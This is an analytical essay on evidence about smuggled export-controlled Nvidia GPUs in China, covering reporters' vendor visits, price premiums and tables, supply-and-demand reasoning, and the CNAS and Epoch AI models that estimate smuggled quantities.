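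Gamers Nexus got closest to the chips. The team travelled through Hong Kong, Shenzhen and several other cities and filmed more than 12 hours of interviews. In Hong Kong they found a pile of GPUs that are now under export controls, and a professor who stressed that they were "legally obtained". They also filmed repairers who work on banned cards. This footage is good proof that the cards are in China, but weak evidence of how many are for sale. The team had less success with bulk stock, and someone threw them out of a warehouse in Shenzhen.

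Gamers Nexus found people through introductions, with each person leading to at least one more. This is a good way to reach people in a closed trade, but people who know each other tend to share rumours, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers. The same problem affects the six investigations as a group. Grunewald and Fist treat reports from several news outlets as independent evidence of large-scale smuggling. The reporters were independent, but many visited the same few blocks of Shenzhen and may have spoken to some of the same vendors.

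### The Washington Post in Shenzhen

In November 2026 Joshua Yang of the Washington Post went to Shenzhen and asked vendors for B300 servers. Several quoted him prices of up to $3.4 million, but they wanted a deposit before they would show anyone a server. The Post did not authenticate any hardware. One vendor said he also sold Nvidia chips to Russians and Iranians, according to Stan.

The visit is good evidence that vendors were willing to discuss a barred product with a stranger and quote a price, even though the US government had tightened its rules only days earlier. The quotes also show that vendors thought B300s would sell at these prices, or at least wanted the reporter to think so.

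The visit doesn't show that any of these vendors had a B300, or that there was one in Shenzhen that day. All the quotes could have come from brokers who hoped to find a server later, and two of them could have had the same server in mind. The claim about Russian and Iranian customers is also untested, and might be a sales pitch from someone who wanted to seem well connected.

The demand for a deposit is hard to interpret because both fraudsters and real owners have reason to make it. A fraudster wants to keep the money, while a real owner is wary of onlookers and informers. If both are about equally likely to ask, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the demand barely changes the odds that the seller has the GPUs. A better test would have been to offer a deposit that a neutral third party would hold and return after the viewing. A real owner could accept this fairly easily, but a fraudster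 would have no GPUs to show.

Later coverage made the finding sound firmer. Ferreira's headline describes B300 servers as "openly for sale in China". This is accurate if it means vendors openly offer them, but many readers will assume the vendors have them in stock.

Zhang and Zhou had both already seen B300 servers in warehouses in Hong Kong or near its border, so the chips were clearly within reach of Shenzhen's brokers. This makes a Shenzhen vendor's offer of a B300 more believable, but it doesn't show which vendors had one.

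### Why few investigators buy

Buying a machine and having it tested independently would settle most of these doubts about that machine. The investigator would film the delivery, record every serial number, and have an engineer check the GPUs with Nvidia's attestation system and run them under heavy load for several hours. To test a seller's claim to have stock on hand, the investigator would also insist on same-day delivery.

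Cost is the most obvious obstacle to a test purchase. At the highest price quoted to the Post, one server would take about 6% of the $55 million that Grunewald and Fist report BIS had for export enforcement in 2024. Newspapers and think tanks have much less. A single older card is affordable, but buying one would provide little evidence about the market for eight-GPU servers.

US law is a further problem. The export regulations forbid people to buy, store or transport an item if they know it was exported illegally, and "knowledge" includes being aware that this is very likely. An investigator who buys a B300 in Shenzhen to prove that it was smuggled could therefore be breaking the regulations, which have no general exception for journalism or research. Reuters noted that individuals who violate the export controls can face up to 20 years in prison, though Grunewald and Fist say criminal penalties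 require a wilful violation.

The prosecutions so far mostly concern people accused of moving chips for profit. Prosecutors in a Florida case alleged that two men used a fake property company to ship Nvidia GPUs to China through Thailand and Malaysia (Fortune, 2026). In October 2026 US authorities arrested the owner of a Californian server business over servers worth more than $300 million, according to *5G CATS*. A journalist who buys one card to test it looks very different and may well face no action. But a newspaper's lawyers can't count on that, and asking BIS for permission in advance would reveal the investigation to the government.

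A purchase can violate sanctions even if the chip itself is lawful. A US buyer may not pay a person or company whose assets the US Treasury has blocked, and a vendor who uses brokers to conceal their identity is hard to check. A vendor who boasts of Iranian customers should make any buyer cautious.

The US government can't easily check for itself whether sellers have the GPUs. Grunewald and Fist cite reports that Chinese law and an agreement between the two countries limit what BIS can investigate inside China. BIS had only six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia.

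Buying also pays the people under investigation. A few thousand dollars for a card makes no difference to a trade worth billions, but the price of a server could finance a small importer's next shipment. An investigator who resold the machine to recover the money would be joining the trade.

Most test purchases need some deception, because few vendors would knowingly sell to a reporter who plans to trace the server. Many news organisations allow undercover work only when the story is important and there is no open way to get it. Pretending to be a buyer can also distort the evidence. If an investigator asks five brokers for 100 servers, the brokers' "wanted" posts could look like real demand.

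People who can't leave China after the story appears may face the greatest risk. A driver, interpreter or warehouse worker may be easy to identify from a video of the delivery. Gamers Nexus wrote that at least one government involved in its story had detained at least one member of the team, but gave no details.

A safer option is to follow a purchase that would happen anyway. A buyer like the university department in Hong Kong could let an investigator watch the delivery and test the cards, so the investigator wouldn't have to spend money or pose as a customer. Buyers who agree will tend to be those with the least to hide, so this works better for small purchases than for large smuggling operations.

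Researchers can also look for GPUs already in use. In October 2026 the Israeli security firm Lava said it had found 32 B300s, enough to fill four eight-GPU servers, through monitoring systems linked to the network of China Telecom, a state-owned carrier (Liu, *Nvidia’s Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network*). Lava didn't need a vendor's cooperation to find them. But a carrier's network serves many customers, so the discovery alone doesn't identify the chips' owner or the vendor who supplied them.

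## What asking prices say about supply

In late 2025, vendors in China asked about 4 million yuan for an eight-GPU B300 server. A year later they asked for 20 million yuan or more. Smuggling probably got harder over that year, but prices also rise when demand grows, and a vendor can raise an asking price without selling anything at that price.

### Calculating the premium

The premium is the price of an item in China divided by its price in a country where vendors can sell it lawfully, usually the United States. Press reports tend to give the percentage difference instead, so a reported "50% premium" is a premium of 1.5 here.

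For a server with a price in yuan, the formula is:

premium = P ÷ (E × (1 + t) × (U − W))

P is the price in China, E is the number of yuan per dollar on the day of the quote, and U is the US price before sales tax. The tax rate t is 0.13 if the Chinese price includes the 13% import tax and 0 otherwise. W is the part of the US price that covers the warranty and technical support. Nvidia told Reuters that it provides no service or support for diverted systems (Pan, Mo and Chen, 2026). Some Chinese vendors offer their own after-sales support, according to DIGITIMES's *Nvidia's flagship chips pour into China via gray channels*, so W may be less than the full cost of official support.

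Both prices also have to be for the same configuration. Two B300 servers can differ in their processors, memory, storage and network cards.

Asking prices can seem to rise when only some of them include tax. In early August 2026, a supplier told 财经杂志 that a forward B300 delivered to Shenzhen cost $1.35 million, or about 9.06 million yuan. A contract he sent the magazine on 8 September gave a price of 10.3 million yuan, and the magazine described this as a rise of a million yuan in a month. But the September price included tax, and the magazine doesn't say whether the August one did. Without the 13% tax, the September price is 9.12 million yuan, so the price may hardly have changed.

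Using the magazine's US factory price of $550,000 and an exchange rate of 6.71 yuan to the dollar, the September contract has a premium of 2.5 after adjusting for tax, or 2.8 without the adjustment. If $50,000 of the US price were for support (an invented figure), excluding it would raise the tax-adjusted premium to 2.7.

Exchange rates matter less, but press conversions can be out of date. Reports on a Financial Times investigation from June 2026 converted 8 million yuan to $1.1 million. At the rate Pan and colleagues used on 30 April, 6.8302 yuan to the dollar, that sum was $1.17 million. An error of 6% makes little difference to a premium of 5, but it could hide most of a premium of 1.1.

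### Asking prices and transaction prices

Buyers usually try to bargain, so the asking price tends to be higher than what they pay. Listings widen this gap because well-priced goods sell quickly and overpriced ones stay online. News reports widen it further when they quote the highest figure reporters heard. The Washington Post's "up to $3.4 million" is the top of the range in November 2026, and the typical quote was presumably lower.

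The asking price can also leave out part of what a buyer must pay or risk. The owner near the Hong Kong border would sell one B300 only with eight forward orders, so the buyer also had to take on the risk of eight more deals. In the AMD deal that Zhang lost, the seller would cover only 10 percentage points of the 13% import tax, and the two sides argued over the other 3.

A broker's commission can be small compared with the price of a server. Zhou proposed a fee of 5,000 USDT (a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar) for each B300, which was about 33,500 yuan, or roughly 0.2% of the price of a 15-million-yuan server. Several brokers may each add a fee, and some surely ask for much more, but fees of this size can't explain a price several times the American one.

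Contracts are better evidence of transaction prices, but they are rare. The September contract was for forward delivery, and its price was about a third below the 15 million yuan or more that vendors were asking for spot servers that month. Forward orders are cheaper partly because the buyer has to wait and partly because the vendor may not deliver. Zhou described owners who agreed to sell a forward B300 for 7 million yuan, but by the time it arrived, spot servers cost more than 13 million. Even after paying a penalty of 30% of the contract price, or 2.1 million yuan, an owner would make 3.9 million more by selling to another buyer.

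A forward price therefore partly reflects the risk that the vendor won't deliver. If buyers lost all their money whenever a vendor defaulted, a 69% chance of delivery would explain the whole gap between 10.3 and 15 million yuan. In practice many buyers should get at least some of their money back, so the delay and the value of having a server immediately must account for part of the gap.

### Building a price series

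To build a useful price series, a researcher asks the same vendors to quote the same server configuration on fixed dates. For each quote, the researcher records whether the price is for spot stock or a forward order, where the vendor will deliver, who pays the tax, how many servers the buyer must take and how long the quote is valid. Quotes from two brokers passing on one owner's price should count as one.

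Comparing each vendor's new price with its previous one is better than comparing averages. Suppose three vendors ask 16, 17 and 18 million yuan, and a week later the cheapest has sold out. The average rises from 17 million to 17.5 million even if the other two haven't changed their prices. Comparing vendor by vendor shows no change, and the researcher records the missing vendor separately as possible evidence of shrinking stock.

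If most vendors drop out each month, there will be too few pairs to compare. The median of all the quotes is then a reasonable fallback, because one absurd price barely affects it.

### The price record since May 2025

Nobody has published a series built this way. The available prices come from news reports, which describe the goods in different ways and rarely say whether tax is included.

The original Financial Times investigation, *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* (Wu and Olcott, 2025), gives prices for eight-GPU B200 servers in May and July 2025. Pan and colleagues found that the price of the B300 had nearly doubled between late 2025 and April 2026. In June, the Financial Times put it at over 8 million yuan, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*.

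财经杂志 then reported Shenzhen spot prices of over 15 million yuan in September and over 17 million on 10 October. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) gives a price of $2.8 million by 9 November. The headline uses "rack" for the unit, and Wu and Olcott also use that word for an eight-GPU server. The South China Morning Post later reported a price of $3 million, as cited in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026).

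| Date | Server | Million yuan | Yuan per dollar | Million dollars | Premium (US price used) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | B200 | Over 4 | 7.16 | 0.56 | 1.8 ($0.30m) | Wu and Olcott |
| July 2025 | B200 | 3–3.5 | 7.16 | 0.42–0.49 | 1.5 ($0.30m) | Wu and Olcott |
| Late 2025 | B300 | About 4 | 6.83 | 0.59 | 1.2 ($0.50m) | Pan and colleagues |
| April 2026 | B300 | About 7 | 6.83 | 1.02 | 1.9 ($0.55m) | Pan and colleagues |
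| June 2026 | B300 | Over 8 | 6.83 | 1.17 | 2.1 ($0.55m) | TechSpot |
| Early August 2026 | B300, forward | 9.06 | 6.71 | 1.35 | 2.5 ($0.55m) | 财经杂志 |
| 8 September 2026 | B300, forward, with tax | 10.3 | 6.71 | 1.54 | 2.8 ($0.55m) | 财经杂志 |
| September 2026 | B300, spot | Over 15 | 6.71 | 2.24 | 4.1 ($0.55m) | 财经杂志 |
| 10 October 2026 | B300, spot | Over 17 | 6.71 | 2.53 | 4.6 ($0.55m) | 财经杂志 |
| 9 November 2026 | B300 | 18.8 | 6.71 | 2.8 | 5.1 ($0.55m) | Downing |
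| November 2026 | B300, highest quote | 22.8 | 6.71 | 3.4 | 6.2 ($0.55m) | Washington Post |
| Early December 2026 | B300 | 20.1 | 6.71 | 3.0 | 5.5 ($0.55m) | 方 |

The premiums in the table leave out tax and warranties. The 2025 exchange rate is implied by Wu and Olcott's conversion, and the US price of the B200 follows from their estimate that Chinese prices were about 50% higher. The prices from late 2025 to June 2026 use the Reuters rate of 30 April, which is slightly wrong for the earliest and latest prices. The rate for August to October is implied by the supplier's August quote. The remaining prices use the official rate, which was 6.7120 on 23 November, according to Xinhua's *Chinese yuan strengthens to 6.7120 against USD Monday* (2026), and 6.7052 on 3 December, according to Xinhua's *Market exchange rates in China* (2026).

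The table supports the conclusion that prices rose steeply, but not a precise estimate of how much. The October spot price is 65% higher than the September contract price, but much of that gap is the difference between forward and spot prices. The apparent fall between November and December comes from comparing the highest of several November quotes with a December quote that may be more typical.

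Documents filed with regulators in Beijing show that the AI company Moonshot agreed in August to rent 32 Supermicro servers with B300s, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Taiwanese news site 鉅亨網 (2026). The headline puts the servers' value 350% above the US price, or 4.5 times that price. This would be about 12 million yuan per server if the US price is $400,000, and about 17 million if it is $550,000. The filing suggests that brokers weren't simply making up the high spot prices that summer, although a valuation in a rental deal doesn't prove what anyone paid for the servers.

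### Choosing the US price

Pan and colleagues at Reuters reported a US price of about $550,000 for a B300 server in April 2026, up from $500,000 in late 2025. In June the Financial Times gave a US price of around $400,000 for the DGX B300, Nvidia's own version. With the lower figure, the June price in China was 2.9 times the US price instead of 2.1 times. Some of the difference between the US prices may come from configuration or from an older list price.

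The choice matters more in late 2026. A $3 million server costs 5 to 6 times as much as one at $500,000 to $600,000. But the $550,000 estimate dates from April. Between May and November, the rental price of a B200 rose 28% for customers without a long contract and 22% for those who signed for a year, according to Silicon Data's figures in 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. If the price of a B300 server rose in line with these rents, it would be around $670,000 to $700,000, and the $3 million server would cost about 4.4 times as much.

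The usual US price may also involve a wait. Stan reports that Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said in November that demand far exceeded supply. A fair comparison with spot stock in Shenzhen would use what an American reseller charges for a server that is ready to ship. If that were $770,000 to $1.2 million, the Shenzhen price would be only 2.5 to 3.9 times the US price. This range is an assumption, and confirming it would require dated quotes from several US resellers. Until then, it's safer to report both calculations than to put "six times the US price" in a headline.

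### Fewer chips or keener buyers

A higher price can mean that fewer chips are arriving or that buyers want more of them. A simple model shows why the price can't distinguish these explanations. Suppose that P is the price in millions of yuan, Q is the number of servers sold in a month, and the market starts with these two equations (all the numbers are invented):

demand: Q = 950 − 50P

supply: Q = 250 + 50P

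Supply and demand are equal at a price of 7 million yuan, with 600 servers sold. If a crackdown removes 400 servers from supply at every price, supply becomes Q = −150 + 50P. The price rises to 11 million yuan and sales fall to 400. If supply stays the same but buyers want 400 more servers at every price, demand becomes Q = 1,350 − 50P. The price again rises to 11 million yuan, but sales rise to 800.

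Someone who saw only the price in the second case might report that smuggling had declined when it had grown by a third.

Even if demand stayed the same, a price rise alone wouldn't reveal how many chips had disappeared, because that also depends on how easily buyers give up or switch to other chips. Nobody has measured this response for smuggled GPUs. The B300's price rose by 75% between late 2025 and April 2026. If a 1% price increase makes buyers want about 1% fewer servers, the 75% rise implies that sales fell by 43%. If it makes them want only about 0.5% fewer, the implied fall is 24%.

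Supply and demand were both changing in early 2026. The four people who spoke to Pan and colleagues said that prices had been climbing since early in the year and rose sharply when the grey market came under pressure after the prosecution of Supermicro's co-founder in March. The timing supports the idea that supply fell. But Morgan Stanley, in a note that Pan and colleagues cite, reported that usage of models from MiniMax, Zhipu and Alibaba had risen by up to six or seven times since December, which would make companies want more servers at any given price. Chinese companies were also still waiting for the H200s that both governments had approved.

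Middlemen can push prices up without any change in the number of chips arriving or in the need for computing power. 财经杂志 met or heard of B300 traders who had previously run restaurants and beauty salons, sold gold or mined bitcoin. Such traders temporarily add to demand when they buy to resell, and an owner who holds back a server because the price goes up every week temporarily reduces supply.

Prices of older chips provide a rough check on whether worldwide demand explains the increases in China. Chinese companies were paying as much as 600,000 yuan for an A100 server by June 2026, about three times the price in late 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Silicon Data found that rents for the A100 and H100 rose much less than those for the B200 between May and November. The periods differ and rents aren't purchase prices, but a worldwide surge in demand seems unlikely to explain why a five-year-old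 machine tripled in price in China. Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, attributes the increase to the smuggling crackdown and a Chinese customs freeze on chips that the United States had approved. The freeze cut lawful supply, so evidence that supply fell isn't necessarily evidence that smuggling did.

### Waiting times and stock claims

The wait for a forward B300 in August 2026 was 8 to 12 weeks, much longer than the week or two that vendors had quoted for older chips in the summer of 2024. This is consistent with tighter supply, although an increase in buyers can also lengthen waits.

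The contract of 8 September promised delivery in batches over 4 to 8 weeks, faster than the August estimate. If fewer and fewer B300s had been reaching China, waiting times should have grown. However, the promise may have been unrealistic, since the penalty for late delivery was only 5% of the contract's value. A record of actual delivery dates would be much more useful.

Claims about stock are easier to collect. In July 2025 a distributor told Wu and Olcott that the market was "like a seafood market" with no shortage. By early December 2026, according to 方, resellers in Shenzhen were saying that the B300 had sold out and that buyers who needed spot stock would have to take an H200, H100 or A100. This is probably the best evidence in the price reports that B300s had become scarce in Shenzhen, since vendors usually have more reason to exaggerate their stock than to deny having any. But resellers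 may also say "sold out" to sell older servers or persuade a customer to sign a forward order.

It also casts doubt on the $3 million figure. If nobody has a B300 to sell, the price is only a guess at what one would cost. A shortage could push the real price higher, or buyers might refuse to pay that much.

### What rents add

A server's rent depends on how many servers are running and how many customers want to use them. The number running changes slowly, because a crackdown on smuggling stops new machines from arriving but doesn't remove old ones. A sudden rise in rents is therefore more likely to come from rising demand.

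Comparing rent with the purchase price can also show whether buyers are paying for computing power or betting on further price rises. Pan and colleagues reported that in April, renting a B300 server in China cost up to 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract. An owner who had paid 7 million yuan would need 37 months of that rent to recover the price, before paying for electricity and staff. An owner who had paid 20.1 million yuan would need about 546,000 yuan a month to recover it as quickly. A much lower rent in December would suggest that purchase prices had risen beyond what computing power was worth to customers.

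The April rent was about $4.80 per GPU-hour, assuming the server ran all month. 方 gives a US rent of $7.19 per GPU-hour in late November. The two aren't equivalent, since one is from an annual contract and rents rose in the months between. Still, Chinese rents in April weren't obviously high, even though the servers cost almost twice as much as in the United States. Many of the servers for rent may have been bought before prices rose.

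Rental indices also differ. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $10.85 per GPU-hour for the B300 on 28 November, about 50% more than 方's figure. Researchers should follow one index over time rather than compare a Chinese figure from one source with an American figure from another.

### July 2025: cheaper B200s

Between mid-May and late July 2025, the price of a B200 server in China fell from more than 4 million yuan to 3–3.5 million. In mid-July, Nvidia's chief executive announced that the United States would again allow sales of the weaker H20 to China. Several distributors told Wu and Olcott that black-market sales dropped noticeably afterwards, and one said that people were "weighing their options".

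When prices and sales fall together, weaker demand is the natural explanation. Companies that expected to buy H20s lawfully had less need for smuggled B200s, even though the B200 was a much better chip. So a rule about H20s could lower the price of B200s without making B200s easier to smuggle.

Growing supply could also explain the lower prices. Nvidia announced the change only about a week before the article appeared on 24 July, and the article gives no price from just before the announcement, so part of the fall, and perhaps most of it, could have happened in May and June. B200s first became available in large quantities in mid-May, and one seller, Gate of the Era, then received at least two shipments of a few hundred servers each.

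New shipments probably lowered prices first, and the H20 news probably reduced sales later. A price quote from 10 July could have helped to separate the two effects. If the price had already fallen to 3.3 million yuan by then, the H20 announcement contributed little to the drop.

Buyers were also hurrying to place orders before expected US controls on exports to countries such as Thailand. This would have pushed prices up, so the combined downward effect of the new shipments and the H20 news may have been larger than the fall in prices.

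### November 2026: a surplus abroad and a shortage in Shenzhen

The new US rule on remote access, announced on 16 November 2026, had opposite effects inside and outside China. Outside China, sellers tried to sell off thousands of B300s once meant to serve Chinese customers. Jack Duhamel, president of GPU Mart, an online marketplace for AI hardware, told CNBC that the surge came directly from the rule, and one seller had given his company that reason. Data centres in Asia also had spare computing power and were "trying to broker it into the US", according to the head of Liquid Compute, quoted in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026).

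The asking price of a B300 server in China stayed around $3 million. Rents for B300s there rose nearly 10% from mid-November, while US rents fell about 7% from October, to $7.19 an hour, according to 方.

These rents make sense if the rule moved demand into China. Before the rule, a Chinese company could rent a B300 in Malaysia instead of Shanghai, which limited the gap between rents in the two places. Once the rule removed that option, many of these customers needed servers inside China, so rents there could rise without any drop in the number of B300s crossing the border. The fall in rents elsewhere had other causes too. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that contract rents for the B300 and GB300 fell 10% in November, which 鉅亨網 attributes partly to new supply.

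The purchase price is harder to attribute to the rule, because it had reached $2.8 million a week before the announcement. According to Downing, Nvidia had already begun requiring some overseas partners to rent at least 51% of their capacity to customers from outside China. That requirement may have pushed Chinese companies towards buying servers before the rule was announced. Traders may also have expected the rule.

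The gap between prices in China and abroad is a rough measure of how hard it is to smuggle servers in. If a smuggler could buy a server abroad for $550,000, move it cheaply and sell it in Shenzhen for $3 million, others would do the same until the gap shrank. A lasting gap suggests that smuggling is expensive, slow or risky, or that smugglers can't get the servers in the first place.

The calculation below assumes that the prices in China include the 13% tax. It also shows the share of servers that a smuggler could lose to seizures and still break even, if losing the hardware were the only cost. That share is 1 minus the ratio of the US price to the price in China without the tax.

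| Date | Price in China after tax | US price | Gap | Break-even loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | $0.52m | $0.50m | $0.02m | 4% |
| April 2026 | $0.91m | $0.55m | $0.36m | 39% |
| Early December 2026 | $2.65m | $0.55m | $2.1m | 79% |
| Early December 2026, high US price | $2.65m | $1.2m | $1.45m | 55% |

The gap in late 2025 looks too small to cover shell companies and freight, so the price probably excluded tax or the smugglers paid less than $500,000. Even so, the increase over the following year is very large. There is no evidence that authorities were seizing close to half of all servers in late 2026, so other obstacles must account for most of the gap.

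Obtaining the servers was probably one of them. According to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, chip sellers were telling cloud companies that they wouldn't supply any GPUs if part of the capacity went to Chinese firms. Nvidia had also reportedly stopped shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries. A surplus of B300s doesn't help a smuggler much if sellers check where the chips are going. Another was the fear of prison, which would have grown after the Supermicro arrests.

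The Chinese reseller that offered Russian customers B300s supposedly stored in Malaysia is consistent with this. If it could easily have moved the servers to Shenzhen, it would have had little reason to look for buyers in Russia, unless Russian buyers would pay as much as Chinese ones. The reseller may also never have had the servers.

A simpler explanation is that too little time had passed. The rule took effect on 19 November, only two weeks before the $3 million report, and forward orders took at least a month to arrive. If smugglers can get some of the surplus servers, prices in Shenzhen should begin to fall in early 2027. A gap of the same size in March would be much stronger evidence that the border had become harder to cross.

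## Estimating quantities from listings and vendor counts

Prices can't show how many restricted GPUs reach China, so researchers have also tried to estimate the number. One way is to add up the stock that vendors claim to have. Another is to multiply the number of vendors by a guess at how many chips each one sells.

### Stock, flow and chips in use

A stock is the number of GPUs on offer at one moment, while a flow is the number that vendors sell over a period. The relation between them depends on how long a GPU waits for a buyer:

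stock = sales per year × average wait in years

If vendors sell 120,000 GPUs a year and each GPU takes a month to sell, about 10,000 are for sale on any given day. If each takes six months, about 60,000 are for sale. A researcher who knows only how many are for sale today therefore can't work out annual sales.

The number of GPUs already in use is a third quantity. Grunewald and Fist cite a Chinese start-up founder who estimated in 2024 that China had more than 100,000 H100s. The listings they found that December implied a stock of about the same size. But the founder was presumably including H100s already running in data centres, most of which weren't for sale, so the match is probably a coincidence.

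### The CNAS stock figure

The figure of around 100,000 H100s matches a simple multiplication:

57 server listings × 1,200 GPUs = 68,400

75 card listings × 400 GPUs = 30,000

total = 98,400 GPUs

The two averages come only from Baidu Tieba posts in which the vendor gave a quantity, but the calculation applies them to every listing, including shop pages on JD.com and Taobao. A small shop that orders one card at a time therefore counts as having 400. Vendors also choose whether to mention their stock, and those with more stock have more reason to mention it. Both problems probably make the total too high.

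An average like this can depend heavily on one post. Suppose nine vendors claim 100 GPUs each and a tenth claims 11,100. The average is 1,200, which gives 68,400 GPUs for 57 listings. If the tenth vendor made the number up, excluding it lowers the average to 100 and the total to 5,700. A list of all the quantities would let readers check for this.

The total also needs correcting for false listings and for lots that appear more than once. Nobody has measured either, so the numbers here are invented. If 40% of the listings are false and each real lot appears twice, the stock is:

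98,400 × 0.6 ÷ 2 = 29,520

Other assumptions give very different results:

| Share of false listings | Each real lot appears once | Each appears twice | Each appears six times |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98,400 | 49,200 | 16,400 |
| 40% | 59,040 | 29,520 | 9,840 |
| 70% | 29,520 | 14,760 | 4,920 |

These results assume that false listings show the same quantities as real ones. If vendors list twice as much in false listings, which they can do for free, the middle figure falls from 29,520 to about 21,100.

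Accounting for unlisted stock raises the estimate again, because the search covered only three sites and large buyers tend to negotiate directly with suppliers. If only 30% of the stock for sale appeared in the listings, the 29,520 real GPUs would imply a total of 98,400, the same as the uncorrected figure. The original estimate could therefore be about right even if most of the listed stock didn't exist, but there is no way to tell without knowing what share of their stock vendors advertise.

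### The CNAS model of annual sales

Grunewald and Fist don't use the stock figure in their estimate of how many chips smugglers brought into China in 2024. Their model has two routes. In the first, shell companies abroad each buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers and send them to vendors in China. The number of chips is:

chips per year = number of vendors × chips per vendor per month × 12

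One analysis estimates that there are around 70 vendors, with a 90% chance that the true number is between 38 and 150. To estimate sales, it assumes that the average vendor sells between 17 and 1,000 chips a month.

When the true value is about as likely to be double an estimate as half of it, the best middle value is the geometric midpoint, the square root of the product of the range's two ends. This is √(38 × 150) ≈ 75 for vendors and √(17 × 1,000) ≈ 130 for monthly sales. Multiplying the two midpoints by 12 months gives about 118,000 chips a year, close to the published median of around 140,000 for the whole model.

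Multiplying the two low ends gives about 7,800 chips a year, and multiplying the two high ends gives 1.8 million. Both results are unlikely because both quantities would have to be at an extreme at once. To find a more reasonable range, Grunewald and Fist use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value from each range, multiplies them, and repeats this thousands of times. One run might have 60 vendors each selling 300 chips a month, or 216,000 a year. The next might have 110 vendors each selling 40 a month, or 52,800 a year. The median is the middle result when all the results are sorted, and the 90% interval leaves out the lowest 5% and the highest 5%.

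The simulation shows how uncertainty in the inputs affects the result, but it adds no evidence about the market. If the input ranges are wrong, ten million runs will reduce random error, but the estimate will still be wrong.

#### Why the vendor count matters less than sales per vendor

The number of vendors is the only input in this model that a researcher can estimate from listings, and it contributes little of the uncertainty. If both inputs have the skewed shape described above, and the range for sales has a 95% chance of including the true value, the first route gives a 90% interval of about 19,000 to 750,000 chips. If researchers knew that there were exactly 75 vendors, the interval would narrow only to about 21,000 to 650,000. If they instead knew that the average vendor sold exactly 130 chips a month, it would narrow to about 59,000 to 235,000.

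Finding out how many chips each vendor sells would therefore help far more than finding more listings, but the evidence on sales is thin. Grunewald and Fist write that news reports suggest an average of about 200 chips per vendor per year, or about 17 a month, which is the bottom of the range they use. If 75 vendors sold 200 chips each, the total would be only 15,000 a year.

They have good reason to use a higher estimate, because reporters also described single deals for 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. A deal for 2,400 chips equals the annual sales of 12 vendors who each sell 200 a year. But they also note that reporters are more likely to hear about large orders, and the upper limit of 1,000 chips a month for the *average* vendor is a judgment about how common such orders are.

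The trade may also be very concentrated. The Financial Times put sales of smuggled chips at over $1 billion in roughly three months of 2025, and one seller, Gate of the Era, handled almost $400 million. At that summer's B200 prices, $400 million would buy about 900 servers, or roughly 7,000 GPUs. A survey of 50 randomly chosen vendors could easily miss a seller of that size and get the total badly wrong.

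The model's sales estimate is also hard to reconcile with the stock figure. If vendors had 98,400 GPUs in stock and sold 140,000 a year, the average GPU would stay in stock for more than eight months, yet the chips were in high demand and vendors were offering delivery within weeks. If GPUs stayed in stock for one month on average, vendors selling 140,000 a year would need only about 12,000 in stock. Either sales were much higher than the model's median, or much of the stock in the posts was GPUs that brokers didn't have but thought they could get. The second explanation is more likely, given how often brokers advertise goods they don't hold.

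#### The cloud-company route

In the model's second route, smugglers set up real cloud companies in South or Southeast Asia, order GPUs in bulk and send some of them to China. Nothing in this part comes from listings. The inputs are:

| Input | Range | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies involved | 1 to 10 | About ten mid-sized providers in each of four countries, with no more than a quarter of them smuggling |
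| GPUs ordered by each | 10,000 to 100,000 a year | Larger orders would attract news coverage |
| Share sent to China | 40% to 99% | A company with no working GPUs would look suspicious |

The geometric midpoints give about 63,000 chips a year. Grunewald and Fist put a 75% chance on only the first route having operated on a large scale in 2024 and a 20% chance on both having done so. The remaining 5% covers the whole framework being wrong. Adding the second route in a fifth of the runs raises the median, which helps explain why the published figure is higher than 118,000.

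Before the 2024 evidence appeared, Grunewald and Aird (2023), in *AI chip smuggling into China*, used the same two routes to forecast how many chips would be smuggled in 2025 if people linked to China tried to do so on a large scale. They estimated 1,500 chips for the shell company route and 14,000 for the cloud company route. Their overall forecast was 5,500 (95% interval 150 to 200,000), partly because they felt that smuggling is harder in practice than it looks.

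The later median of 140,000 for 2024 is about 25 times as high. The two estimates are compatible, since the later median falls inside the earlier interval and reporters had uncovered much larger deals in the meantime. But the model's basic structure barely changed, so nearly all of the increase comes from new assumptions about its inputs.

### The Epoch AI estimate

In April 2026, Epoch AI made two estimates of the computing power smuggled into China up to the end of 2025. The resale estimate starts with vendors inside China, and the diversion estimate starts with chips that allegedly went missing from lawful supply chains. Every smuggled chip should appear in both totals, so in theory the two should agree.

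The resale estimate uses the CNAS range of 38 to 150 vendors for 2024. For 2025 it uses a wider range, 20 to 200, because fewer reports that year included vendor counts. The geometric mean of the new range is about 63 vendors, slightly lower than for 2024, so any growth in the estimate must come from other inputs.

Sales per vendor are again 204 to 12,000 chips a year, or 17 to 1,000 a month. But for April to July 2025, when the United States barred the H20, Epoch AI allows for a rate of up to 40,000 chips a year per vendor, to include operations as large as Gate of the Era.

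Epoch AI also changes how the simulation treats differences between vendors. The CNAS model draws one average for all vendors in each run, so a high draw raises every vendor's sales and the interval becomes very wide. If each vendor's sales varied independently, the high and low ones would mostly cancel out and the interval would be too narrow. Epoch AI compromises by giving the whole market good and bad years while also letting each vendor vary. This is more realistic, but how much of the variation vendors share is another guess.

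#### Sales that bypass vendors

Some companies arrange their own smuggling without buying from a vendor. To account for them, Epoch AI divides the total by the share of chips it assumes go through vendors and brokers. Its median for that share is 82%, with a 90% interval of 57% to 96%. The adjustment adds 22% to the total at the median, and 75% and 4% at the low and high ends of the interval, respectively.

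The 82% share is so high mainly because all the known smuggling cases involved middlemen. But as Epoch AI acknowledges, middlemen are easier for reporters to find than companies that buy only for themselves, because middlemen need customers. The true share that bypasses middlemen could therefore be larger. The 82% also includes middlemen who don't advertise, such as a broker who finds every customer through friends and would never appear in a Taobao search.

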